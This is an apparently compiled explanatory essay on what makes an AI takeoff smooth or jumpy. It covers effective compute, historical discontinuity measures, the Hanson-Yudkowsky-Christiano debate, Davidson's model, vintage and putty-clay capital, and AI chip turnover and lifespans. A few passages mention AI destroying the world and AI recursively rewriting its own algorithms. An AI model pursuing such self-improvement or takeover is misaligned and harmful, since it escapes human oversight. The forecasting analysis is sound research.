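# Hardware constraints and algorithmic leaps: what decides how smooth an AI takeoff is

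## Takeoff, compute and the meaning of smoothness

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly as useful as a human worker to far more useful than any human. Writers disagree about where it starts and ends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, describes takeoff loosely as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives a definition that is easier to model, in which takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them.

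Broadly, AI improves when developers get more compute, meaning physical computing capacity, or find better algorithms and data that let them get more out of the compute they have. Chips come out of factories batch by batch, but a better algorithm is information, so its owner can in principle copy it to every suitable chip within days. Economists call an improvement embodied if firms can get it only by buying new equipment, as with better chips, and disembodied if it raises the output of equipment they already own, as many better algorithms do.

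### Speed is one thing, smoothness another

Most of the older terms for takeoff describe its speed. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Smoothness is a separate property that describes how closely progress follows its earlier trend. In CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, speed means how quickly AI becomes superintelligent, while continuity is closer to a measure of surprise. Any combination of speed and continuity is possible.

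| | Smooth | Jumpy |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | AI becomes able to do a few more percent of office work each year for thirty years | Thirty years of near-standstill, broken by two or three inventions that each bring a decade's progress overnight |
| **Fast** | AI goes from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in three years, along a curve that forecasters could have drawn beforehand | A research team finds one missing idea, and within days its AI goes from well below human level to far above it |

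A takeoff can be both fast and smooth. Suppose world output takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one. The last doubling would be unlike anything in economic history, even though it follows the same pattern as the earlier ones. Growth like this, where the growth rate keeps rising, counts as "continuous, but fast" under the definitions in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. Discontinuous progress would require a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a sudden step either in what AI can do or in how quickly that is changing.

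### What the best system can do, and how much AI is at work

Smoothness also depends on whether one is tracking frontier capability or deployment. Frontier capability is what the best existing AI system can do, whether or not its owner has released it. Deployment is how much AI work of a given quality is done in the world.

Suppose a laboratory discovers a training method that makes its next model as good as a senior engineer. The frontier jumps on the day training ends, but deployment may still be slow because the laboratory may have chips to run only a few thousand copies, customers have to change how they work, and in some trades a regulator has to agree first. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The *Astral Codex Ten* essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains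 that the car needs government approval, while AI could destroy the world without it.

The reverse can happen too. If the cost of an AI bookkeeper falls by 30% a year, little changes until it drops below a human bookkeeper's wage, and then many firms have a reason to switch at about the same time. The whole economy can behave similarly. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in two parts, one driven by AI and one driven by everything else. In an invented example, the AI part is 1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grew about 4% in the past year. It grows 12% in the next year and 83% in the year after that, and in the third year it multiplies by more than five. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching only total output would see explosive growth with hardly any lead-up.

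### Effective compute

Compute has three uses. Training compute produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers on large amounts of data. Experimental compute is for the many smaller runs that show researchers which methods work. The rest runs finished models, and that share limits how many copies can work at once. Roughly speaking, training and experiments advance the frontier, and running models is deployment. However, AI systems that do AI research also advance the frontier, using compute meant for running models. Owners can also move many chips from one use to another. This is one reason people worry about a hardware overhang, which is a stock of existing chips that could train or run far more powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

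Better software and more hardware combine in a simple identity:

**effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute**

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better software and data cut the compute needed for a given capability. Davidson illustrates it with the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip: one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If the 2025 developer also has five times as many FLOP to spend, effective compute is fifty times higher. Physical compute breaks down further, into dollars spent multiplied by FLOP per dollar. Since the factors multiply, their growth rates add:

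growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of spending

The identity treats a tenfold rise in any of its three terms the same way. But spending ten times as much on chips means ordering them, housing them and finding the electricity, which takes time and leaves traces that outsiders can see. A tenfold rise in algorithmic efficiency could come from one good idea. Effective compute is also only an input. Ten times as much of it does not make a model ten times as useful, and a steady rise in it could still produce an uneven rise in what AI can do.

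### Measuring a jump

Talk of "jumps" stays vague until someone says how big. AI Impacts did so in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last substantially updated in 2020. The unit is years of progress at the earlier trend:

size of jump = (progress since the last data point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years that actually passed

In an example from AI Impacts, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithm. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts a jump of zero if nothing happens for a century and then the expected century of progress arrives all at once. The researchers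 also had to judge by eye which past trend to extend. They called a jump robust only where the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

AI Impacts looked at 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty contained a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century. These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts sought out technologies that seemed likely to have them. Even so, several famous breakthroughs did not produce a ten-year jump. The rating of the best chess program, on the list AI Impacts used, never jumped by ten years between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also didn't jump by that much in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, won its competition.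 In that case, however, the researchers had only two years of earlier data for comparison.

Whether progress looks smooth can depend on the metric. In energy released per weight of explosive, nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar, though the evidence for this is weak. The *Astral Codex Ten* essay gives a hypothetical example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. A year's growth from 5 to 15 yields a minor academic paper, while a year's growth from 66 to 200 transforms society, yet both years look identical on a logarithmic graph.

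Ten years is also far too high a threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses a 2007 chess program that was a little over five years ahead of trend as its example of a discontinuity. A lower threshold makes sense for algorithms, so "algorithmic leap" here means a single software advance worth more than one year of the earlier trend in algorithmic efficiency.

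An example shows why a jump equal to even a few years of progress matters. Suppose effective compute grows 10,000-fold in eight years on each of two paths. On the steady path, it grows about 3.2-fold every year. On the stepped path, it grows only about 2.4-fold a year, but at the end of year four a new algorithm multiplies it by ten overnight.

| | Steady path | Stepped path |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
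| Year 2 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Year 4, just before the step | 100 | 32 |
| Year 4, just after the step | 100 | 316 |
| Year 6 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Year 8 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both paths have the same start, end and average speed. At the stepped path's earlier rate, a tenfold gain would have taken 2.7 years, so the jump equals 2.7 years of progress. That figure depends on the trend before the jump, and in a field already improving tenfold a year, the same algorithm would have been worth one year. If some dangerous ability appears at a level of 100, both paths reach it at the end of year four. Extending the earlier trend gives the right date from the beginning on the steady path, but a date sixteen months too late on the stepped path, and nothing in the data before the step would have corrected that forecast.

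### Where the dispute came from

The argument over takeoff took its present form in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

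One of Yudkowsky's two reasons was feedback. *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares a constant investment in a bond, where returns grow linearly (y = mt), with reinvesting the returns, where growth is proportional to the amount already there (dy/dt = my) and so is exponential. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms similarly uses its improvements to make further improvements. Yudkowsky thought this process would either fizzle out or explode, and was unlikely to move at a pace humans could keep up with. A commenter objected that m can take any value, so the equation alone doesn't determine whether growth is fast or slow. Yudkowsky's argument is an early version of what people now call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own software progress on fixed hardware.

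Yudkowsky's other reason, which does not depend on feedback, was that hardware had advanced so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". Hanson doubted that any one idea could have such a large effect. In a later passage that Luke Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson observed that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance.

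In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual view as a testable prediction that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year. His main argument was that before anyone builds something remarkable, someone can usually build a slightly worse version that is already very valuable. Yudkowsky offered as counterexamples the atomic bomb, which has no slightly worse version, and the human brain, which is not so different from a chimpanzee's and yet let humans take over the planet. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains remained, whereas AI companies select for usefulness and would make such gains as they went. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

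The historical record somewhat favours Christiano. AI Impacts found no argument it considered convincing that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, though it called the question open. But it counts a jump as large only if it equals at least a century of progress. A jump of two or three years, which was enough to ruin the forecast in the worked case above, would be far too small to qualify.

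Davidson's 2023 model quantified the gradual view by calculating the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, with anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows. In a toy version with human investment alone, it grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once developers can no longer claim a rising share of the world's AI chips, so takeoff lasts eight years. In a fuller simulation, additional bottlenecks lengthen takeoff to twelve years, but letting AI automate part of the research shortens it to five. When Davidson varied the uncertain inputs over thousands of combinations, the median was about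 three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years. Davidson guessed that going from AI that matches human professionals to AI that far surpasses them would then take less than a year, mostly because of software improvements.

Davidson's three-year estimate comes from a model that assumes a smooth takeoff. The model assumes that some amount of compute, however huge, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later software progress only reduces that amount. It also assumes that AI reaches human level by improving and scaling up the existing paradigm of machine learning, and that its capabilities rise continuously with research effort. It leaves out the lag between developing an AI and putting it to work. Davidson adjusted the final forecast by eye to allow for sudden advances and for delays. The median stayed at three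 years, but the range widened at both ends, to a one-in-ten chance of less than about four months and a one-in-ten chance of more than twenty years.

That adjustment by eye stands in for most of what Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about. A better method requires knowing which input drives progress and whether it arrives gradually.

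## Vintage-capital and putty-clay models

Since the 1950s, economists have argued about how much technical progress is built into new equipment and how much comes from using existing equipment better. Their models were about factories and workers, but they can also be used to work out how long an improvement takes to reach a whole stock of machines. That delay largely determines whether a sudden invention causes a sudden rise in output.

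The models grew out of dissatisfaction with Robert Solow's growth theory of 1956 and 1957, in which technical progress raised the output of every worker and every machine, however old the machine was. By 1960, Solow thought it a "striking assumption" that "old and new capital equipment participate equally in technical progress" (quoted in Greenwood and Jovanovic, *Accounting for Growth*, 2001), since many innovations have no effect until somebody builds them into a new machine and somebody else buys it.

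### Solow's vintage model

A vintage is all the machines that firms bought at one date. Solow gave each vintage its own production function, which is a formula for how much output comes from given inputs. In 2002 the economist Whelan, in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, applied the model to computers. Leaving out buildings and other ordinary capital, the output at time t from machines bought at time v is:

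Q(v,t) = A(t) × L(v,t)^α × C(v,t)^(1−α)

C(v,t) = I(v) × e^(γv) × e^(−δ(t−v))

L is the number of workers using that vintage, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is labour's share of income. C is the vintage's effective capital, which has three terms. I(v) is the number of machines firms bought. e^(γv) is their quality, which improves exponentially at rate γ from one vintage to the next but is fixed once a machine is built. The last term is wear, which removes a fraction δ of the vintage each year. A(t) stands for everything that makes all vintages more productive at once, such as a better way of organising work.

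It looks as if anyone using this model would have to keep track of every vintage separately, but Solow found that they add up neatly. A firm keeps assigning workers to a vintage until the last worker's extra output only just covers the wage. That extra output depends on A(t), which is the same everywhere, and on the amount of effective capital per worker. Since every vintage faces the same wage, effective capital per worker must end up the same on all of them, so a vintage with half as much effective capital gets half as many workers and makes half as much output. Adding up the vintages then gives a single stock, C(t), and a production function of the same form as before:

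Q(t) = A(t) × L(t)^α × C(t)^(1−α)

Suppose machines improve at a rate of 20% a year and never wear out. A firm owns 100 new machines and 100 that are five years old. Each old machine counts as e^(−1), or 0.37, of a new one, so the firm has the equivalent of 137 new machines. It puts 73% of its workers on the new machines and keeps the old ones running with the rest.

Technology can now improve in two ways. If A(t) doubles, output doubles the same day, with the same workers and machines. If an engineer doubles the quality of the newest design, output doesn't change until firms start buying it. In Greenwood and Jovanovic's version, the effective capital stock grows by the quality of new machines times the amount invested in them, minus wear, so without investment there is no gain. A better algorithm that runs on existing chips works like a rise in A(t), while a better chip works like a rise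 in e^(γv).

Some features of real economies fit this picture better than the older one. Greenwood and Jovanovic point out that the price of American equipment fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods after the Second World War, as one would expect if better machines kept making old ones obsolete. The best plants in an industry can also be two or three times as productive as the average, or more, which is hard to explain if every plant benefits equally from new technology.

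### Johansen's putty-clay model

Solow's firms can put any number of workers on any machine at any time. This is unrealistic for many factories, because a production line designed for twelve people needs about twelve people. Johansen (1959), in *Substitution versus Fixed Production Coefficients in the Theory of Economic Growth*, assumed that an investor can choose among many combinations of capital and labour before building a machine, but that the machine then needs the same amount of labour for the rest of its life. *From Macro Growth to Disaggregated Production Studies* (Førsund and Vislie, 2011) recounts that the economist Edmund Phelps later named this "putty-clay", because capital is soft while the investor is still choosing and hard once it is in place. Solow's version, where capital stays soft, is "putty-putty".

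The models also differ in what determines a machine's quality, which *Investment in vintage capital* (Jovanovic and Yatsenko, 2010) treats as the important difference. In Solow's model quality depends only on the machine's date, while in a putty-clay model the investor also chooses it, for example by paying more for a machine that needs fewer workers. Investors who expect wages to rise have a reason to buy labour-saving machines now, since they can't change the labour requirement later.

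Under fixed proportions, a machine is worth running only as long as its output is worth more than the wages of the people who operate it. Suppose a machine produces $60 of output per hour of labour, the wage is $40 an hour, and wages rise by 3% a year. The machine covers its wage bill for just under fourteen years, and then the owner scraps it even if it still works. In Johansen's original model, firms retired machines only for physical reasons, and Phelps and others added the economic ones. Faster progress in new machines pushes wages up faster and so shortens the life of old ones, which releases workers to operate the new equipment. In Solow's model, firms never need to scrap a working machine, because they can keep running it with less and less labour as wages rise.

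One of Johansen's results bears directly on smoothness. In a version where machines last forever, the economy's long-run growth rate is the same as in an ordinary growth model with flexible capital, but the economy with fixed machines takes longer to reach it because it still has its old equipment. In another version, where machines break down at a constant rate, a *higher* breakdown rate can raise long-run output, but only if technology improves fast enough for the benefit of earlier replacement to outweigh the loss of the machines.

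### Embodied and disembodied change

The distinction between embodied and disembodied change applies to both models and matters most for takeoff. In Solow's notation, a rise in e^(γv) is embodied and a rise in A(t) is disembodied. In a 1964 survey quoted by Førsund and Vislie, Frank Hahn and Robin Matthews wrote that in the embodied case "the manna of technical progress falls only on the latest machines".

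Johansen's later work gives a way to compare the two. In Førsund and Vislie's simplified version, growth in a putty-clay economy's output is the sum of three terms:

growth in output = (growth rate of A × total output) + (output of newly installed machines − wages of their workers) + (wage × growth in the number of workers)

The first term is disembodied change, which multiplies everything the economy makes. The second is embodied change, which depends only on the machines installed in the period. Wages are subtracted because many of the workers on the new machines came from old machines that barely covered their wages, and the output of those old machines is now lost. The third term adds back the output of people new to the workforce.

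Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, and the machines it installs in a year produce 6 and employ workers who earn 4. If the workforce doesn't grow, the new machines add only the difference, 2, to output. If a better design doubles what these machines produce, with the same workers at the same wages, they add 8, which is 6 more than before. If a better method doubles what every machine produces, output rises by 100. The two inventions are equally impressive to an engineer, but the method adds about seventeen times as much output as the design (100 against 6) because it improves every machine in the economy, not just the newest ones.

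Greenwood and Jovanovic observe that society pays to invent a technology once but to implement it once per user. They cite an estimate by Jovanovic that implementation costs in the United States exceed research costs by about 20 to 1. A disembodied improvement avoids the cost of new machines, though people may still have to learn how to use it.

In 1964 the growth accountant Edward Denison wrote that the distinction was "of little importance for policy in the United States", after calculating that making the capital stock a year younger would hardly affect output. Research on vintage models largely collapsed in the late 1960s and revived in the 1990s. In *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, Licandro attributes the collapse to this controversy and to the technical difficulty of the models.

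Denison's calculation was reasonable for the equipment of the time. If machines improve by 4% a year, a stock that is one year younger is about 4% better, and with capital earning roughly a third of income, this raises output by a little over 1%. If machines improve by 40% a year, the gain is about ten times as large. Greenwood and Jovanovic instead object that the two kinds of progress call for different growth policies even if the average age of capital hardly matters.

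### How quickly a stock becomes new

A short derivation shows how much embodiment slows things down. Suppose a better machine appears at time 0, and from then on firms buy only the new kind. The total number of machines grows at a steady rate g, and a fraction δ of existing machines leaves service each year. Both rates are continuously compounded. If there are K machines at the start, then after t years:

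- the total is K × e^(gt)
- the surviving old machines number K × e^(−δt)
- the old machines' share of the total is e^(−δt) ÷ e^(gt) = e^(−(δ+g)t)

The rest of the stock must be new:

**share of the stock that is new after t years = 1 − e^(−(δ+g)t)**

Setting this to one half and solving for t gives a half-renewal time of ln 2 ÷ (δ + g), or about 0.69 ÷ (δ + g). Depreciation and growth have the same effect in this formula. A stock can become mostly new because old machines wear out or because new ones outnumber them.

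The rates in this example are illustrative. A factory's stock of machines loses 8% a year and grows by a net 3% a year, so δ + g = 0.11, and the stock becomes half new in 0.69 ÷ 0.11 = 6.3 years. A stock of AI chips loses 20% a year and triples every year. Tripling is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, about 1.10, so δ + g = 1.30, and the stock becomes half new in 0.53 years, or 6.4 months.

| Time since the better machine appeared | Factory stock, new share | Chip stock, new share | Share reached by a disembodied gain |
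|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 6 months | 5% | 48% | 100% |
| 1 year | 10% | 73% | 100% |
| 2 years | 20% | 93% | 100% |
| 5 years | 42% | over 99% | 100% |
| 10 years | 67% | over 99% | 100% |

The chip stock changes about as much in a month as a factory's machines do in a year. Suppose a new machine or chip is three times as good as the old one. After a year, the average factory machine is only 1.2 times as good as before, while the average chip is almost 2.5 times as good. Both improvements are embodied in new equipment, but only the factory's equipment changes slowly enough to give its owner much protection from the shock.

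So embodiment by itself smooths very little when the stock is growing fast. New hardware arrives gradually in both examples, but the half-renewal time is six years for the factory and six months for the chips. Almost all of that difference comes from growth. If the chips never wore out, their half-renewal time would rise only from 6.4 months to 7.6, the time a tripling stock takes to double. If they kept wearing out at 20% a year but the stock's growth fell to the factory's 3%, the half-renewal time would be three years. The smoothing effect of hardware is therefore weakest during a building boom and returns when the boom ends.

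The formula omits the time suppliers spend converting their factories, because it measures from when firms can buy the better machine in whatever quantity they want. It also assumes that all firms switch at once, whereas firms usually adopt a new technology gradually, often along an S-shaped curve. Finally, it counts machines rather than their capacity. If the new machine is three times as productive, the new machines provide half of total capacity once they make up a quarter of the stock, which takes 2.6 years in the factory and under three months for the chips.

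The formula also describes a whole stock of equipment, so it is more useful for deployment (the amount of AI work being done) than for the frontier. A company that buys the first large batch of a better chip can train a better model on it while most of the world's chips are still old. A disembodied gain doesn't have to wait for new equipment in either case. It can reach every machine at once unless copying, compatibility or the people involved slow it down.

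### When a working computer is worth scrapping

The right value of δ is not obvious. Whelan noticed that official American statistics for 1997 had mainframe computers depreciating by 30% a year even after adjusting for the better quality of new models. Only cars, printers and a few other kinds of equipment had rates close to that or higher. In Solow's model, any depreciation left after the quality adjustment should be physical wear. But mainframes don't wear out that fast, and the estimates were based on IBM machines, which at the time came with a contract under which IBM repaired or replaced anything that broke.

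Whelan's explanation is that computers cost money to run. In his model, the owner pays an annual support cost equal to a fraction s of the machine's original price, so a $1,000 computer with s = 0.15 costs $150 a year in maintenance and technical staff. (The consulting firm Gartner estimated in 1999 that firms spent $2.30 on IT workers and consultants for every dollar of hardware.) The machine's contribution to output falls over time because the firm moves its workers to newer computers. The owner scraps the machine when that contribution drops below the support cost, even though it still works as well as when it was new.

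The purchase has to pay for itself before then. Whelan's model therefore has two conditions, which together fix the retirement age T:

- at age T, the machine's yearly product equals s × its purchase price
- over the T years before that, the discounted total of product minus support cost equals the purchase price

For mainframes, the best fit to the data was a support cost of 17% of the purchase price and a physical decay rate of zero. The two conditions then give a retirement age of about 6.4 years, assuming Whelan's interest rate of 6.75% and an illustrative 20% yearly fall in the quality-adjusted price of new computers. Per dollar of purchase price, a mainframe produces about 62 cents a year when new and 17 cents when its owner scraps it. If computer prices fall at 40% a year instead, retirement comes after about 4.1 years, because better machines arrive sooner even though the old one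 is just as durable.

The official figures were wrong because they counted a fall in resale value as a loss of working capacity. Whelan compares a computer to a lightbulb that burns at full strength for exactly ten years. At nine years old, the bulb is worth very little but gives as much light as a new one. After correcting the error, Whelan found that the stock of mainframes doing useful work in 1997 was 72% larger than the official figure. The stock was 44% larger for personal computers, which Whelan assumed behave like mainframes, and 24% larger for storage devices. The larger stocks raised the estimated contribution of computers to American growth in 1996–1998 from 0.57 to 0.82 percentage points a year. Printers were an exception. Their prices fell more slowly, and ordinary depreciation fitted them just as well.

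So the δ in the share formula should be the rate at which machines actually leave service, which can be far below the rate at which they lose value. This rate can also change. Suppose a software improvement unexpectedly doubles what an installed computer produces, while the support cost and the price of the output stay the same. At a 20% yearly decline, the value of the computer's output then takes about three and a half years longer to fall to the support cost, so the 6.4-year life becomes almost ten. A disembodied gain can thus raise the output of existing machines and also keep old machines in use that their owners were about to discard. The effect shrinks if every competitor gets the same software and the price of the output falls. Scarcity also extends machines' lives, since an old computer is worth keeping when a new one is hard to get.

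### Energy, and how long the long run is

The best-known application of putty-clay capital is to energy. When the price of oil rises, a country's energy use barely changes for a while. But countries where energy has long been expensive use much less of it than countries where it has long been cheap. *Models of energy use* (Atkeson and Kehoe 1997, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999) explains both facts with the same model. Investors choose among types of machine that need different amounts of energy, and after that choice a machine's energy requirement is fixed. Any extra energy is wasted, and too little leaves part of the machine idle.

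A price rise therefore changes which machines firms buy next but has almost no effect on how existing machines run. Suppose that after a rise in the energy price, all new machines use half as much energy as the old ones. By the share formula, energy use per machine in the illustrative factory stock falls by 5% in the first year and by 44% after twenty years. An economist who looked at one country from year to year would conclude that firms can't reduce their energy use, while one who compared countries would conclude that they can.

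An older model by Robert Pindyck and Julio Rotemberg also fits both facts, but for a different reason. In their model, capital and energy are complements even in the long run, and firms adjust slowly because changing their capital is costly. Atkeson and Kehoe calculated the effect of a tax that doubles the price of energy, and found that output eventually falls by 33% in the Pindyck–Rotemberg model but by only 5.3% in the putty-clay model. Models that fit the same past data can therefore give very different estimates of how much a permanent shortage would reduce output.

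Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. In a putty-clay economy it is low in the short run and higher in the long run, so a bottleneck can look absolute at first and mild later. This adjustment takes less time when the capital stock turns over faster. In the chip stock from the example above, the same halving of energy needs in new equipment would cut energy use per machine by 36% in the first year.

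The earlier *Putty-Clay Capital and Energy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 1994) shows that fixed machines also make a rise in the energy price lower value added by more than a matching fall raises it. Suppose energy makes up 5 of every 100 dollars of cost, which leaves 95 dollars of value added, and no machine can change how much energy it uses in the short run. If the energy price doubles, the extra bill is 5 dollars, and value added falls at once by 5.3%. If the price halves, the saving is only 2.5 dollars, and value added rises by 2.6%. With flexible capital the fall would be 3.6% and the rise 3.7%, because firms would use less energy when it became expensive and more when it became cheap.

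Few machines stop in these calculations. With energy at 5% of costs, the energy price has to rise more than sixfold before any firm leaves equipment idle. At 15%, roughly the figure for manufacturing, the price has to more than double. Even when machines need a fixed amount of an input, whether a shortage shuts them down also depends on that input's share of total costs.

### Capacity limits

In a putty-clay economy, every machine worth running can already be fully staffed, and hiring more people then adds little output because they have nothing to operate. *Putty-Clay and Investment* (Gilchrist and Williams, 1998) includes this limit in a model of the business cycle. Each machine needs one worker at full capacity. Machines differ in productivity, partly because of age and partly because of luck, and firms run only those whose output is worth more than the worker's wage.

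To see the effect of this limit, Gilchrist and Williams simulated a 10% rise and a 10% fall in the cost of labour. When labour becomes more expensive, firms immediately shut down their least productive machines, and output and employment fall sharply. When labour becomes cheaper, firms would like to expand just as much but don't have the machines, so output hardly moves at first and rises only as they build new capacity. The two responses take six to eight years to look alike.

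The result depends on the machines being fairly similar. If their productivity varies widely, some idle machines are always only slightly too unproductive to run, and firms can expand by bringing these back into use a few at a time. With enough variation, the model behaves almost exactly like Solow's. Capacity limits are therefore sharpest where all the equipment is about equally productive and already in use.

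The same paper has the most direct evidence on smoothness, because it compares embodied and disembodied improvements in the same economy. Gilchrist and Williams asked how much of the next year's change in output someone who knew the model could forecast. Their measure is a ratio that is 0 if every change is a surprise and 1 if none is.

| Kind of permanent improvement | Flexible machines (Solow) | Fixed machines (putty-clay) |
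|---|---|---|
| Disembodied | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Embodied | 0.25 | 0.83 |

In American data the ratio was about 0.6 to 0.7. Disembodied improvements come as a surprise in both models, since most of the eventual gain in output arrives straight away. Fixed machines barely change this, because the improvement makes existing machines better without waiting for new capacity. Embodied improvements are highly predictable, but only when machines are fixed. With flexible machines, firms respond to a better design by immediately hiring more people to work with the old equipment, partly to produce the new equipment faster, so output still jumps. Progress in this model is smooth when an improvement needs new machines and firms can't get much more out of the old ones in the meantime.

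These figures come from an economy that resembles the factory stock, where machines wear out at 8.4% a year and growth is about 3.3%. An economy whose equipment triples every year would complete the same gradual adjustment far sooner, so the 0.83 should not be applied to AI chips.

Gilchrist and Williams tested whether real economies work like this by fitting a mixture of the two models to American data. In the best fit, putty-clay production made up about half to two-thirds of output, depending on the specification, and they could strongly reject a share of zero. In one version, embodied improvements accounted for just 4% of the variation in output over a year and 11% over five years, against 76% and 63% for disembodied ones, with labour costs making up the rest. When they also required the model to match how predictable output is, the estimated role of embodied improvements fell to about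 zero. Even the best mixture failed a formal test of fit, so these shares are rough.

These shares describe fluctuations, however, not the long-run trend. Gilchrist and Williams cite an estimate by Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues that 60% of postwar technical progress in the United States came embodied in new capital. Both findings can hold because new equipment could have supplied most of the steady improvement while causing few of the fluctuations.

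## How far AI chips, models and workplaces are fixed once built

The putty-clay model assumes that the ratio of workers to equipment is fixed once the equipment is installed. Whelan thought this reasonable for an industrial plant but less so for computers, because a firm can easily move workers off an old computer when a better one arrives. Firms gradually moved workers from mainframes to networked PCs as PCs improved, and kept older inkjet printers as backups when good laser printers became cheap. Whelan therefore built on Solow's model, which allows the ratio to change, though the main result, that computers lose value faster than they lose working capacity, would also hold in a putty-clay model.

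The choice matters more for takeoff, because in Gilchrist and Williams' simulations embodied improvements were highly predictable only when machines were fixed. AI also involves more than one kind of equipment. Chips, the buildings that house them, trained models, and workplaces organised around what the models can do are each fixed in different ways and for different lengths of time.

### Chips

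Most AI runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), which are among the most flexible kinds of equipment. A GPU runs whatever program its owner loads, so existing GPUs can use a faster way of doing the same calculation as soon as someone writes the code. To that extent, software progress is disembodied, meaning that it doesn't require new equipment.

The owner of an AI chip can't change how much memory it has, how quickly it reads that memory, how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, or which number formats its fast circuits handle. A program that needs these in different proportions from those the chip provides leaves part of it idle. Nvidia's V100, for example, reads 900 gigabytes a second from memory. If a model takes up 9 gigabytes, one pass through its weights (the numbers set in training) takes a hundredth of a second. An ordinary language model needs one pass for each token (a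 word or part of a word), so no user gets more than 100 tokens a second. An algorithm that stores each weight in half the space doubles that limit, but one that only halves the arithmetic doesn't raise it.

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s ran Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, and each V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory. Standard software splits every layer across several chips, which must exchange partial results at each layer. This suits Nvidia's newer H100 and B200, whose links are three and six times as fast as the V100's. Cao and colleagues wrote software that instead gives each chip whole layers, in a chain of up to 80 chips, so that each chip only has to pass a finished result to the next.

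The new software needed no new chips and no retraining, but the old hardware still ran the large model very slowly. Dividing the cluster's output by the number of chips gives this comparison:

| | V100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 125 | 989 | 8 |
| Tokens a second per chip, 8-billion-weight model | 1,750 | 29,300 | 17 |
| Tokens a second per chip, 70-billion-weight model | 12 | 2,490 | 210 |

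The H100 is rated as eight times as powerful as the V100, but on the large model it produces 210 times as much output. The V100s also used about thirty times as much electricity per token. An advance can therefore be available to every chip at once and still help some generations far more than others. If the advance is a bigger model, the oldest chips may benefit very little.

Some newer model designs also suit the newest hardware best. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which may sit on different chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that large models of this kind run best on the latest systems, such as one linking 72 chips, although the older H100 can still be the best value for training.

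Old chips eventually lose software support too. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming toolkit in August 2025, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). The chips still work, but they can now run new methods only if someone writes code for the older toolkit.

### How long chips last

*Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar, 2025) puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, but the companies that own the chips spread their cost over five or six. Amazon and Oracle moved from five years to six in 2024, though Amazon went back to five for some equipment, and Meta later moved from five to five and a half, according to DSHR's Blog (2025). Assuming a longer life raises reported profits by lowering the yearly cost. Hardware bought for $40 billion costs about $13 billion a year over three years, and half that over six. The investor Michael Burry called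 the practice of assuming longer lives "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", as Fortune (2025) reported.

One argument that AI chips have short lives is that they wear out. Kshirsagar cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, or three at most. Zeoli traced the estimate to a single post from 2024 and compared it with records of actual replacements. In one American research cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 record covers less than five months, which is too short to show how those chips age. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran almost 28,000 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had a serious type of memory error. Cao and colleagues lost one GPU out of 128 in a year, after removing weak ones at the start.

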